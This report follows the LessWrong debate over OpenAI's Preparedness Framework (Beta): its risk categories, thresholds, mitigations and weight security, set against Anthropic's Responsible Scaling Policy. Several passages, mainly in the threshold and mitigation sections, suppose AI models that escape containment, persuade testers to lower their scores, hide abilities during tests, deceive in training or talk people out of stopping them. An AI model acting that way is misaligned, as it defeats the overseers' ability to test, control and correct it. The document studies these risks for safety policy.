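# The LessWrong debate on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 to January 2024

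## What OpenAI published and who responded

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The 27-page document set out how the company would test its models for catastrophic risk, and at what level of danger it would stop releasing or developing a model. Over the next five weeks, several writers on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed it and proposed changes. They mostly liked its structure. Their main objection was to where OpenAI had set its danger thresholds. One writer thought a model could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the highest danger level. The writers also asked what would count as making a dangerous model safe, and whether anyone at OpenAI could block a release that its leadership wanted.

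OpenAI defines catastrophic risk as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of severe harm or death for many people, up to and including threats to humanity's existence. The framework does not cover biased or offensive output, which OpenAI handles elsewhere. As the "beta" in the title suggests, OpenAI described its danger levels as speculative and expected to revise them.

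### How the framework works

OpenAI tracks four areas in which a model might become dangerous, which it calls tracked risk categories. It scores a model's risk separately in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Low means the area is not yet a significant problem. A threshold is the capability at which a model moves up to the next level. Medium matters most in practice because it is the highest level at which OpenAI may release a model.

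| Category | What it covers | What it takes to reach Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Using a model to break into or disrupt computer systems | The model makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by saving them more than twice the time |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats | Using a model to help create such weapons | The model gives people who are already experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat |
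| Persuasion | Getting people to change their beliefs or act on them | The model persuades about as well as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper |
| Model autonomy | A model acting on its own: gaining resources, copying itself, improving AI | The model reliably chains actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase |

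The High and Critical levels describe far more alarming abilities, up to doing AI research without human involvement. Some dangers are in categories a reader might not expect, such as deception, which is tested under persuasion. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", risks that fit none of the four categories, and to add categories as it found them. A single category is enough to trigger the framework's rules because, according to OpenAI, a model's abilities may improve at different rates, so it could become dangerous in one area while remaining harmless in the others.

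The scores come from evaluations, or evals, which test whether a model has a given dangerous capability. OpenAI designs these to test for the worst case it knows of. Testers write prompts to draw the capability out, and they also train copies of the model further (fine-tuning) for the specific misuse. A model that fails to help with an attack when asked casually may do much better with these prompts and further training.

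OpenAI said it would run the evals before, during and after training, including every time effective compute more than doubles or there is a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the amount of computation that goes into training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If OpenAI doubles the computation and also finds a method that needs only half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. A training run that ends at eight times the effective compute of the last tested model passes three doublings, and OpenAI should run the evals at each one.

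Each category gets two scores. The pre-mitigation score measures the model without any safeguards. OpenAI then tries to lower the risk with mitigations: training the model to refuse certain requests, removing material from its training data, or offering it only to trusted users. It runs the same evals on the safeguarded version, again looking for the worst known case, to get the post-mitigation score. OpenAI uses the pre-mitigation score to decide how tightly to guard the model and how much mitigation it needs, and the post-mitigation score to measure the remaining risk.

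Both numbers go on a scorecard, which the company's Preparedness team keeps up to date. The beta contains only a mock-up, in which persuasion and model autonomy fall from Medium to Low after mitigation and every other category is Low both before and after. Sample tests appear beneath it. In one, biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a biological agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and a GPT model, and OpenAI compares their success rates. In another, the model tries to buy server space. The results are only placeholders, "X%" and "Y%", so readers in December 2023 were judging a design without real measurements. OpenAI later replaced the scorecard with what its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls Capabilities Reports.

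### The three rules and a worked example

The scores feed into three rules, which OpenAI calls safety baselines:

- OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores Medium or below in every category after mitigation. Deployment here means release for use outside the company.
- OpenAI may develop a model further only if it scores High or below in every category after mitigation. Work that makes the model safer may continue regardless. For a model that is Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also requires dependable evidence that it will not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to.
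- If a model scores High or above in any category before mitigation, OpenAI must tighten security to keep anyone from stealing it. That might mean cutting access to a short list of named people, or running the model only in restricted environments.

A forecast can trigger any of the three. OpenAI wrote each rule to apply when it reaches the level in question or expects to.

Before mitigation, a hypothetical model scores High in cybersecurity, Medium in persuasion, and Low in the other two categories. OpenAI trains it to refuse requests for help with attacks and blocks some of the tools an attacker would want. In the second round of tests, the model scores Medium in cybersecurity, and its other scores are unchanged.

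The security rule applies in full because it depends on the model's score before mitigations such as refusals. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might train the refusals away. OpenAI must also have the stronger security in place by the time the model reaches High, so it can't wait for the final test results.

Since no category is above Medium any more, the deployment rule allows OpenAI to release the model, but only the version with the mitigations. If cybersecurity had stayed at High, OpenAI would have had to hold the model back, however harmless it was in the other three categories. It might still have been able to release the model to trusted parties only, because it counts that restriction as a possible mitigation.

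Under the development rule, OpenAI could keep training the model because it would be at High, not Critical, even with no mitigations. OpenAI would repeat the tests the next time effective compute doubled. If cybersecurity risk then reached Critical before mitigation, OpenAI would need safeguards that brought it back to High before developing the model further.

OpenAI describes a similar scenario in which a model scores High in persuasion rather than cybersecurity. The Preparedness team reports the score. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews such reports, accepts the evidence and recommends mitigations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, makes the decision, which the board of directors may reverse. In a second scenario, the team finds a much more effective way of prompting its models, updates its projections, and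 concludes that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then halts that model's training until it has mitigations that will hold the risk at High.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2023

On 17 November 2023, a month before the framework appeared, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on a new initial board.

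OpenAI had begun work on the framework before this shakeup. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), a statement of 26 October for a British government summit on AI safety, described the development of a Preparedness Framework. The news article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* nevertheless presented the framework as a retrenchment after the shakeup. The crisis did change how people read the framework, because a plan for who may overrule whom at OpenAI would have seemed dry in October.

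LessWrong readers also had in mind the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, had published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the safeguards a model requires based on what it can do. Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, Anthropic wrote the policy with help from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. A few days after the policy came out, ARC Evals published a general outline that other companies could follow. OpenAI's beta has much the same structure under a different name.

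People had spent the autumn arguing about whether responsible scaling policies were a good idea. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* called them a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, but argued that they would do harm by default and that companies should start from the risk-management methods of other industries. The name also annoyed people because it seemed to assume that a company could keep scaling up its models responsibly. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that he was one of many who had objected to it as inaccurate. By December, LessWrong users already had arguments about this kind of document and a rival one to compare with OpenAI's.

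### The responses in order

Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety policies closely, posted first, on the day of publication. His *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023) introduced the document as OpenAI's "responsible scaling policy (though they don't call it that)", summarised the rules and called it "a good day for AI safety". The next day he added a note taking back most of the praise. He still liked the structure but now feared that the thresholds for High and Critical were far too high. He later wrote about such policies under the name AI Lab Watch, including *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the beta's successor.

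A good part of the debate took place in the comments under that post. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, asked what the "mitigations" would be, and the later reviews took up his question. Other commenters set up prediction markets about the framework or argued over whether LessWrong should drop the label "RSP". One asked why the post was not also on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for more technical work. Stein-Perlman also posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the discussion happened on LessWrong.

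Mowshowitz followed on 21 December with a commentary, published on LessWrong and in his newsletter, which carries long weekly surveys of AI news. The commentary is the most detailed of the responses and goes through OpenAI's text passage by passage. He also guessed at a real scorecard, which OpenAI had not done. On a scale where Low is 1 and Critical is 4, he put GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, at about 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.7 for CBRN threats (with a question mark), 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy. If those guesses were roughly right, none of the three rules would have restricted anything OpenAI was selling at the time, so the argument was about models that did not exist yet.

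Akash (2024), who posts under that single name, published *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations* on 2 January 2024. Akash approached the subject from government policy and doubted that voluntary promises from individual companies would ever be enough. In a footnote, Akash favors a moratorium on superintelligence and a single international project to build advanced AI safely. But Akash set most of that aside to focus on what OpenAI's team could realistically change. The post refers readers to Mowshowitz for a summary of the framework. It builds on Wentworth's question about mitigations and on Mowshowitz's argument for vetoes, which would let one person or body block a release or further development alone. It offers a concrete suggestion with nearly every criticism.

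*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework & Some Suggestions for Improvement* (simeon_c, 2024) was the last of the main responses. It came from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, which had submitted its assessment to OpenAI as feedback. The assessment lists five ways in which the beta improved on Anthropic's policy, then makes ten suggestions, several of which borrow from established practice in fields such as nuclear safety. A SaferAI member posted the LessWrong version on 22 January 2024. It ended by inviting disagreement and drew no comments.

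## The overall verdicts and the comparison with Anthropic's policy

The main reviewers all thought the framework was not enough, but none rejected it outright. Stein-Perlman praised it at first, partly because he thought it good for a company to decide in advance how it would respond to dangerous test results and to make that decision public. He also found it hard to imagine OpenAI producing this text without having thought seriously about safety. The next day he wrote "praise mostly retracted; oops". He still preferred the framework to no policy, but he had expected something stronger from OpenAI, and he asked readers for counterarguments.

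Mowshowitz had expected less and came away more hopeful. Although he found the document very vague in several places, he was glad that he and OpenAI could now "talk price", or haggle over terms, because OpenAI had accepted that some models would be too dangerous to release or even to continue training. They could now argue about where to draw the line, though he added that they were "often still far apart" on that.

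Mowshowitz was fairly patient about the framework's vagueness. Gunn, a biologist with a doctorate, had called OpenAI's proposed testing process nonsense that no scientist seemed to have helped write. Mowshowitz agreed that the specific criticisms needed answers, but thought Gunn was asking for a procedure that a laboratory could run that day, which OpenAI had not yet tried to provide. Tejal Patwardhan, of OpenAI's Preparedness team, marvelled that the lab behind ChatGPT would also "ship so hard on safety". Mowshowitz was not ready to describe the framework that way, but he called it a large move in the right direction, especially if OpenAI kept to its spirit as well as its letter.

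Akash expected voluntary commitments to fall short and put more hope in rules that governments could apply to every company building such systems. Akash left aside objections such as competition pushing everyone to move incautiously. Akash praised OpenAI for being fairly concrete about what would make it pause and for promising emergency drills. OpenAI had committed to at least one a year, but Akash wanted one a month, or five a year to begin with. Akash also hoped the team would write recommendations for governments, perhaps for a licensing scheme.

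The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, took a similar position in its advice to a US standards agency. It judged both companies' policies a net gain but no substitute for public policy. It compared the problem to climate change, where no single company is responsible for rising seas. It also worried that lawmakers might feel less need to act if companies looked careful. If so, a well-made voluntary policy could delay the government rules that Akash preferred.

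If OpenAI's mitigations turned out to be shallow, Wentworth would consider the plan "probably net-harmful" compared with not pretending to have one, but he would consider it a clear improvement if they were thorough. A commenter predicted that a careful reading would lead him to the harsher verdict. A milder reaction in the same exchange was that OpenAI had not really explained how it would deal with misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) but had still written "a fairly reasonable document with some fairly concrete commitments".

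SaferAI gave no overall grade. It credited OpenAI with five improvements on Anthropic's policy:

- more frequent testing
- a board that can reverse the chief executive's decisions
- drills and other measures that build a safety culture
- a process for finding risks that nobody yet tests for
- forecasts of how risk grows as models get larger

SaferAI valued the forecasts because a company that can predict that a model will be dangerous can avoid training it. Its ten suggestions included lower thresholds and outside members for the Safety Advisory Group. It also wanted OpenAI to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, measure its safety culture as the nuclear industry does, and report incidents to other AI companies. Three of the ten suggestions referred OpenAI to Anthropic's policy for ideas or wording.

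One of those three was the publication of test results. Anthropic (2023) had promised to publish its results after releasing a model, where possible, and sometimes with a delay for safety reasons. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that OpenAI had made no such promise about its scorecards. OpenAI did later publish research on whether its models help people create biological threats.

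### The name and the tone

Akash, who had already criticised the way Anthropic presented its policy, much preferred OpenAI's writing. Akash found Anthropic's text corporate in style, with its main points buried, and some of it seemed meant to convince readers that Anthropic was a serious company. Akash also thought it gave policymakers the impression that the situation was under control. The name "Preparedness Framework" had the opposite effect, because it would naturally lead policymakers to ask what there is to prepare for, and Akash wanted people new to AI safety to ask that question.

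Akash was about 80% confident that policymakers and other non-experts would find OpenAI's text much clearer than Anthropic's. Akash expected that policymakers given an hour with each document would better summarise the concrete points of OpenAI's, but admitted that this view might only reflect personal taste in reading. Akash also thought OpenAI's invitations to send feedback might mean that it would use the feedback well, or only that it was good at making people such as Akash feel welcome, but gave the team the benefit of the doubt.

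The complaint about reassurance is a little unfair to Anthropic, which compared its scheme to "building the airplane while flying it" and wrote that positive evidence of a model's safety was generally impossible to obtain at the time. But a busy official might read only the title, and "responsible scaling" does sound like a settled matter.

In the comments under Stein-Perlman's post, one person complained that he had used Anthropic's label for OpenAI's document when OpenAI seemed to be gently moving away from it. They suggested renaming LessWrong's "Responsible Scaling Policies" tag to "Preparedness Frameworks". Stein-Perlman replied that "RSP" was imperfect but established, and that his friends used it for all such documents. He predicted that the term would change only if METR or several leading companies tried to change it together. Until then, he thought people should argue about terminology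 occasionally and otherwise follow standard usage. Another commenter answered that labels matter most to people who aren't following closely, such as a policy adviser with five other issues to cover.

Both sides of the dispute over the name had a point, because they had different readers in mind. Stein-Perlman's friends knew what an RSP was and would not be misled by the term. The Federation of American Scientists, writing for government, chose "Preparedness Framework" because it shared the usual objection to the name of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI used the older term in the beta, crediting other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies".

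### How often to test, and with what margin

OpenAI's clearest advantage was its promise to test more often, running its evals at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic would run its own at every fourfold increase. Over a training run that raises effective compute sixteenfold, OpenAI would test four times and Anthropic twice. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's schedule great, but noted that pushing a model to its limits at each doubling would be slow and expensive. He also warned that no small team of testers, however skilled, can find everything that the whole internet will find after release.

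SaferAI argued for the shorter interval, citing research by Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This ability appeared in full over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI reasoned that another ability might appear over a threefold increase or less and change how dangerous a model was, which would make Anthropic's interval potentially unsafe.

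The arithmetic supports SaferAI, but only if such faster abilities exist. Anthropic's tests at every fourfold increase would always include at least one during a fivefold increase, so they would have caught in-context learning as it emerged. They could miss an ability that emerged over a threefold increase if it started to appear just after one test and was complete before the next. OpenAI's tests at every doubling would catch that ability, but could miss one that emerged over less than a doubling.

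Anthropic also planned for progress between tests. It designed its evals to trigger at abilities slightly below the ones it feared, and aimed for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute. If a dangerous ability would appear at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the warning should come at 10. In the worst case, a test just short of 10 units gives no warning and the next test comes just short of 40. That test would trigger the warning, and the model would still need about 50% more compute to reach the danger point.

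OpenAI had no equivalent buffer. A model that scored just below a threshold could be trained with almost twice the effective compute before anyone tested it again, and it might be above the threshold for most of that time. On paper, Anthropic's policy therefore gave more protection, even though its tests were less frequent. Stein-Perlman admired the buffer but noted that the placement of the thresholds is what ultimately matters, whether or not a company calls the gap a buffer. He suggested that OpenAI treat a model as High once tests showed it was close to High.

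OpenAI was relying partly on forecasts in place of a numerical margin, since a forecast of High or Critical risk can trigger its rules. Forecasts are a weak substitute for such a margin when nobody outside the company can check them. Anthropic also prepared forecasts before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI gave few details about its forecasting, and Mowshowitz also wanted to know how the company would do it.

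However, in an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its evals to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the resulting risk minimal.

Under its schedule, Anthropic would also repeat the tests every three months, even if effective compute had not grown. A finished model can become more dangerous without another large training run, because people find better prompts, cheaper fine-tuning methods and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. SaferAI thought that within a year of a model's release, such methods would probably be better than anything the testers had tried. It asked OpenAI to explain how it would deal with this and suggested Anthropic's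 three-month interval as an example to follow.

### Protecting the weights

OpenAI's cybersecurity category does not cover the theft of a model's own weights, and the reviewers thought Anthropic had handled this risk better. Anthropic said that before training a model at ASL-3, its next level of danger, it would have security strong enough that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. OpenAI required stronger security for models rated High or above, but listed only measures that this "might require".

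Mowshowitz objected to the word "might" there. He thought OpenAI should already be limiting access to its weights and algorithmic secrets. As the leading company, it had the most to lose from a theft, and he thought the theft of its next model would be quite bad for everyone even if that model was safe enough to release. For a model that could carry out highly effective cyberattacks or get around OpenAI's own security, he considered physically disconnecting the system from other networks a bare minimum.

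Akash and SaferAI each proposed a standard that OpenAI could adopt:

| Policy or proposal | Attackers without a state behind them | States |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's beta | Stronger security from High, no attacker specified | No separate standard |
| Anthropic, for ASL-3 | Unlikely to succeed | Can succeed only at significant expense |
| Akash | Unable to steal models by the time they reach High | Unable to steal models by the time they reach Critical, or High in model autonomy |
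| SaferAI | Unable to steal Medium models | Unable to steal High models, even after spending billions |

SaferAI's proposal is roughly one risk level stricter than Akash's. It would also have applied immediately if Mowshowitz was right that GPT-4 Turbo was already at Medium in cybersecurity. SaferAI described its security standards as "Google-level" for Medium and "military-level" for High. The Federation of American Scientists thought even Anthropic's security target was too low. States may well want a model that could help cause a catastrophe, so a cautious company would try to make theft by states unlikely too.

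### One dangerous skill or general ability

Akash's most interesting criticism was that lowering a model's risk score may not make the model safe. Suppose a model scores High because it can develop a new biological weapon. OpenAI adjusts the model until it no longer does so, the score falls to Medium, and OpenAI is then allowed to release it. Akash objected that a model able to invent such a weapon must be very good at scientific reasoning in general. The adjustment removes the weapons skill but leaves that general ability, which could be dangerous in some field that OpenAI doesn't test. Akash therefore wanted certain safeguards in place before OpenAI went any further, even if it had removed the weapons skill.

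Akash thought Anthropic's safety levels fitted this view better because they roughly track a model's general capabilities. Akash suggested that OpenAI keep its four categories and add similar levels, each with a list of things to do before proceeding.

A model reached Anthropic's ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. These criteria did not really measure general intelligence. Akash's case is stronger on the consequences of reaching ASL-3. Either result put the whole model under the full set of ASL-3 safeguards, and the company could not lower the model's level through more training. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could undo safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost, so it classified a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless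 of whether the model would refuse to use them.

OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact, but it kept them separate so that specialists could design the tests for their own field and the company could choose narrow safeguards instead of broader, more disruptive ones. These are good reasons to test each danger separately, but they don't answer Akash's question about what a High score in one category implies about the rest of the model. OpenAI's security rule partly answers it, since the rule depends on the score before mitigation and still applies after mitigation has removed the dangerous skill.

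Mowshowitz was also inclined to add one or two categories for raw capability, intelligence and economic value, partly because of unknown dangers and partly because competition might push people to hand their decisions over to a very capable model. A reader of his newsletter, who said they had no technical background, found it odd to build something general enough for superhuman persuasion and then train it never to persuade. The reader asked why companies didn't instead build narrower systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

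### What remains of the differences

Anthropic has since dropped or loosened several features these writers recommended to OpenAI. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. It no longer ties its tests to a multiple of effective compute, so the comparison of 2x with 4x is out of date.

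Anthropic still uses the safety levels, but only as names for safeguards it already has in place. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and it now sets thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons or automating AI research. In that respect, its policy has moved closer to OpenAI's categories and away from what Akash liked about it.

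Anthropic has retained more of its commitment on security. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls. For certain more dangerous abilities, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly level 4 on a security scale from RAND, a US research institute, but it does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors do not.

The original commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell behind has changed in the same way. Anthropic now commits to delays mainly where it has a clear lead or where all its closest competitors have strong safety measures, because if one careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It thinks third-party oversight of all the leading developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice, which is close to what Akash wanted in January 2024. AI laws in California, New York and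 the European Union have begun to do some of this, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts company policies of this kind among their foundations.

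## Whether the thresholds and mitigations would stop a dangerous model

Most of OpenAI's rules have no effect until a model reaches High or Critical. If OpenAI set those levels too high, it could follow every rule and still build something disastrous. It defined them roughly as follows:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without human help, the model develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
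| CBRN threats | The model helps people with only basic training, or helps experts create something new | It helps almost anyone, helps experts create something far more dangerous, or does the work itself |
| Persuasion | The model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | The model does open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself | It survives and copies itself in the outside world, gets its own weights past current security, or does AI research entirely alone |

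### Where the danger begins

Stein-Perlman feared that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. If he was right, OpenAI's rules would have let the company keep developing such a system. He did not describe one, but other reviewers identified ways a dangerous model might stay below the thresholds. A model that could break into most of the world's software, but not all of it, would not meet the first Critical definition in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to replace "all software projects" with a majority of them, or even "a substantial percentage". SaferAI suggested that a model just below the threshold in every category might be more dangerous than one that had crossed a single threshold, and OpenAI's separate scores would not show the combined danger.

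The High level in cybersecurity has another gap, because it requires the model to work without human help. Mowshowitz imagined a GPT-5 that let many moderately skilled people carry out serious attacks, as long as they kept helping it. It would score below High, so OpenAI could release it. He thought it was far from obvious that releasing it would be responsible, especially if attackers got the model at the same time as the people defending important systems.

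He also thought High and Critical were too close together. In cybersecurity, a model that met both halves of the High definition instead of just one would almost be at Critical. He saw so little difference between some of the paired CBRN definitions that he thought both should be High or both Critical. If the levels were that close, a model could go from High to Critical between two rounds of tests.

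Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to stop training before a model reached Critical. OpenAI's rule covered forecasts that a model would reach Critical, but it let OpenAI keep training a model with Critical abilities if mitigations held the measured risk at High. Mowshowitz responded, "No no no no no!" and argued that nobody knows whether training such a model is safe in itself. He said OpenAI should either bring the underlying abilities back down to a secure High or, at minimum, isolate the model and stop enhancing it.

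The autonomy category shows why he was worried. One ability rated Critical is escaping despite current security, including OpenAI's own. A model may already have escaped by the time testers confirm that it can. A model rated Critical for persuasion might likewise talk its testers into giving it a lower score.

A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post defended the levels. Outside the autonomy category, they took High to mean the ability of a skilled professional and Critical to mean superhuman ability, and they argued that the world already has many skilled people who could do harm and has survived. But they thought the High threshold was set too high for persuasion, because it seemed to compare models with people like Nelson Mandela or Barack Obama, and few such people would work for a model's price of cents per thousand tokens (word fragments).

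This concession weakens the rest of the defence. Skilled attackers are also scarce, and a model with their abilities would be easy to copy. OpenAI made the same argument about strong persuasion, which normally takes a lot of human effort but which a model could produce at almost no cost. The defence also leaves out autonomy, the category that worried Mowshowitz most.

SaferAI thought many of the High and Critical thresholds were substantially too high, and it proposed using numbers to debate them. In its example, an employee leaks a model and a terrorist uses it to kill 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. If experts estimated the chance of this at 0.1% to 1%, the expected toll would be 80,000 to 800,000 deaths. Even with a tenfold range, people could say whether they accept that risk, which they can't do with a phrase like "country-wide change agent".

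### Use inside OpenAI

OpenAI could not release a High model, but its own staff could use one. A footnote in the beta defines deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so the deployment rule does not cover internal use. Stein-Perlman added this to his post, calling it an unfortunate limitation, and noted that Anthropic's policy counted internal use as deployment.

The gap matters most for autonomy, where a High model can do useful AI research. Akash saw a substantial chance that using such a model internally would speed up AI progress enough to cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI systems improve themselves. OpenAI agreed that a High model would offer "an immediate speedup for AI research", but thought the gains might be limited, partly because the model would still lack free access to computing power.

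Akash suggested that OpenAI either lower the autonomy threshold or describe specific procedures for preventing an uncontrolled intelligence explosion when staff used such models. The second suggestion addresses the risk more directly, because lowering the High threshold would have brought in stronger security sooner but still allowed staff to use the model.

Stein-Perlman raised a related concern about Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. If OpenAI had to share its models and Microsoft could release them, even a very good framework would not prevent the release of a dangerous one. A commenter answered that the deal excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But a model might become dangerous before then.

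### What counts as a fix

Wentworth's question about mitigations applies wherever OpenAI sets the thresholds. He described two extremes. At one, OpenAI trains the model against its own test suite until the model stops doing the bad thing, which he compared to covering up a problem "until the red light stops blinking". At the other, researchers work out in full mechanistic detail how the model produces the dangerous behaviour, then remove it by several methods. They fully understand each method and expect it to be sufficient alone, well beyond the test that triggered the warning.

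Nobody could meet the second standard in 2023, and OpenAI did not say how far it intended to stay from the first. Akash asked OpenAI to give examples of adequate safeguards or admit that it did not yet know of any. Akash wanted it to at least rule out training against the tests.

Mowshowitz illustrated the same problem with a scale on which Medium begins at 2 and High at 3. Suppose a model scores 3.2 in cybersecurity before mitigation, and one set of mitigations lowers that to a robust 2.0 while another lowers it to 2.9. Both versions count as Medium, so OpenAI may release either. Suppose users then find better prompts than the testers did, and the true risk is 0.2 higher than measured. The first version is still Medium at 2.2, but the second is at 3.1, so OpenAI has released a High model without breaking its rules. Mowshowitz mostly accepted releasing a model that only just reached Medium,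 but he definitely did not accept releasing one that had merely avoided High in internal tests.

He found an example in OpenAI's mock scorecard, where mitigations lower a model's political persuasiveness to that of a poor article. If the mitigation is to refuse political requests, the model is still just as persuasive on other subjects. He suggested testing persuasiveness on harmless subjects. If a model can persuade people to keep a gratitude journal, he would not assume it couldn't sell them branded thank-you cards.

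SaferAI explained how repeated patching could make matters worse. In what it called the naive method, a company whose model hits a threshold goes back to an earlier copy, changes something such as the mix of training data, and tries again until the model passes. SaferAI cited research by Berglund and colleagues as evidence that a model's underlying abilities are hard to change late in training. Many of the changes would therefore be shallow, and the company would be selecting for models that show weaker abilities in tests than in real use.

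In a hypothetical example, a company trains 100 versions of a model. Five no longer have the dangerous skill, 15 still have it but don't show it in the tests, and the other 80 fail. The company discards the 80 whose danger it could see, so 15 of the 20 it keeps are still dangerous. SaferAI also raised the more troubling case of a model that behaves well in training because it is deceptive, which this kind of selection might favour.

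SaferAI preferred two other approaches, though it thought both needed more research. One was unlearning, which aims to remove a capability thoroughly without further training. The other, which it tentatively favoured most, was to use smaller models to predict when a dangerous capability would appear, so that the company could build in mitigations from the start of the final training run.

In one reply to this kind of criticism, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had agreed that following the letter of the framework would not be enough, but pointed out that some tests are hard to game. If red-teamers (skilled attackers hired to break a model's safeguards) fail, that is good evidence for releasing the model with those safeguards, even if they look improvised. This argument is strongest for human misuse and weaker for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

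Another reply was that some mitigations are more thorough than others. If OpenAI filtered the relevant biology out of the training data, one commenter would not be particularly worried about the model regaining that knowledge later, although a much more capable model might be able to work out the missing parts. A model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge. OpenAI listed both filtering and refusals as possible mitigations without saying when it would require filtering.

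Commenters also expected OpenAI's separate work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, to complement the framework. This was broadly OpenAI's plan, but the beta set no standard for how far the research had to get. It required only "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks uninstructed. Mowshowitz asked what progress on superalignment OpenAI would need before it could reasonably continue past High.

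### What changed in version 2

OpenAI replaced the beta with a second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. In its list of changes, OpenAI called running the same capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". Stein-Perlman made the same objection to the beta in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that safeguards usually work if a tester simply asks for something dangerous, but that users can get around them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. He also wrote that OpenAI had ignored its promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse.

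Under version 2, OpenAI assesses the safeguards and no longer has to bring a model's score down to Medium before release. To release a model rated High, it might argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had no practical use in its work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz regretted losing them because the full scale had let people discuss how close a model was to danger. He did not think the release rule had really changed, since both versions let OpenAI release a model with High abilities if it judged the safeguards good enough.

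OpenAI raised some thresholds and lowered others. Critical in cybersecurity now requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software. This is close to the change Mowshowitz had requested, although he considered the category essentially unchanged. OpenAI also split up model autonomy and kept only AI self-improvement as a tracked category. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. Critical requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

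Mowshowitz thought the second Critical test would come far too late. At the pace it describes, a generation of improvement takes about four weeks, so OpenAI would have gone through at least three generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. He had heard that OpenAI meant this test only as a backstop to the first, but he thought the first test, a superhuman researcher, also set the bar much too high. Stein-Perlman did not find models below the High threshold scary in this category.

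Under the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself would have been rated Critical. In the new version, this ability became a subject for further research, with no High or Critical level. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, having decided that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and planned to handle it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz was "definitely not okay" with this, because a sufficiently persuasive model might convince people not to stop it. Stein-Perlman thought removing persuasion was right, though he was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Outside LessWrong, Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were similarly split over the new version as a whole.

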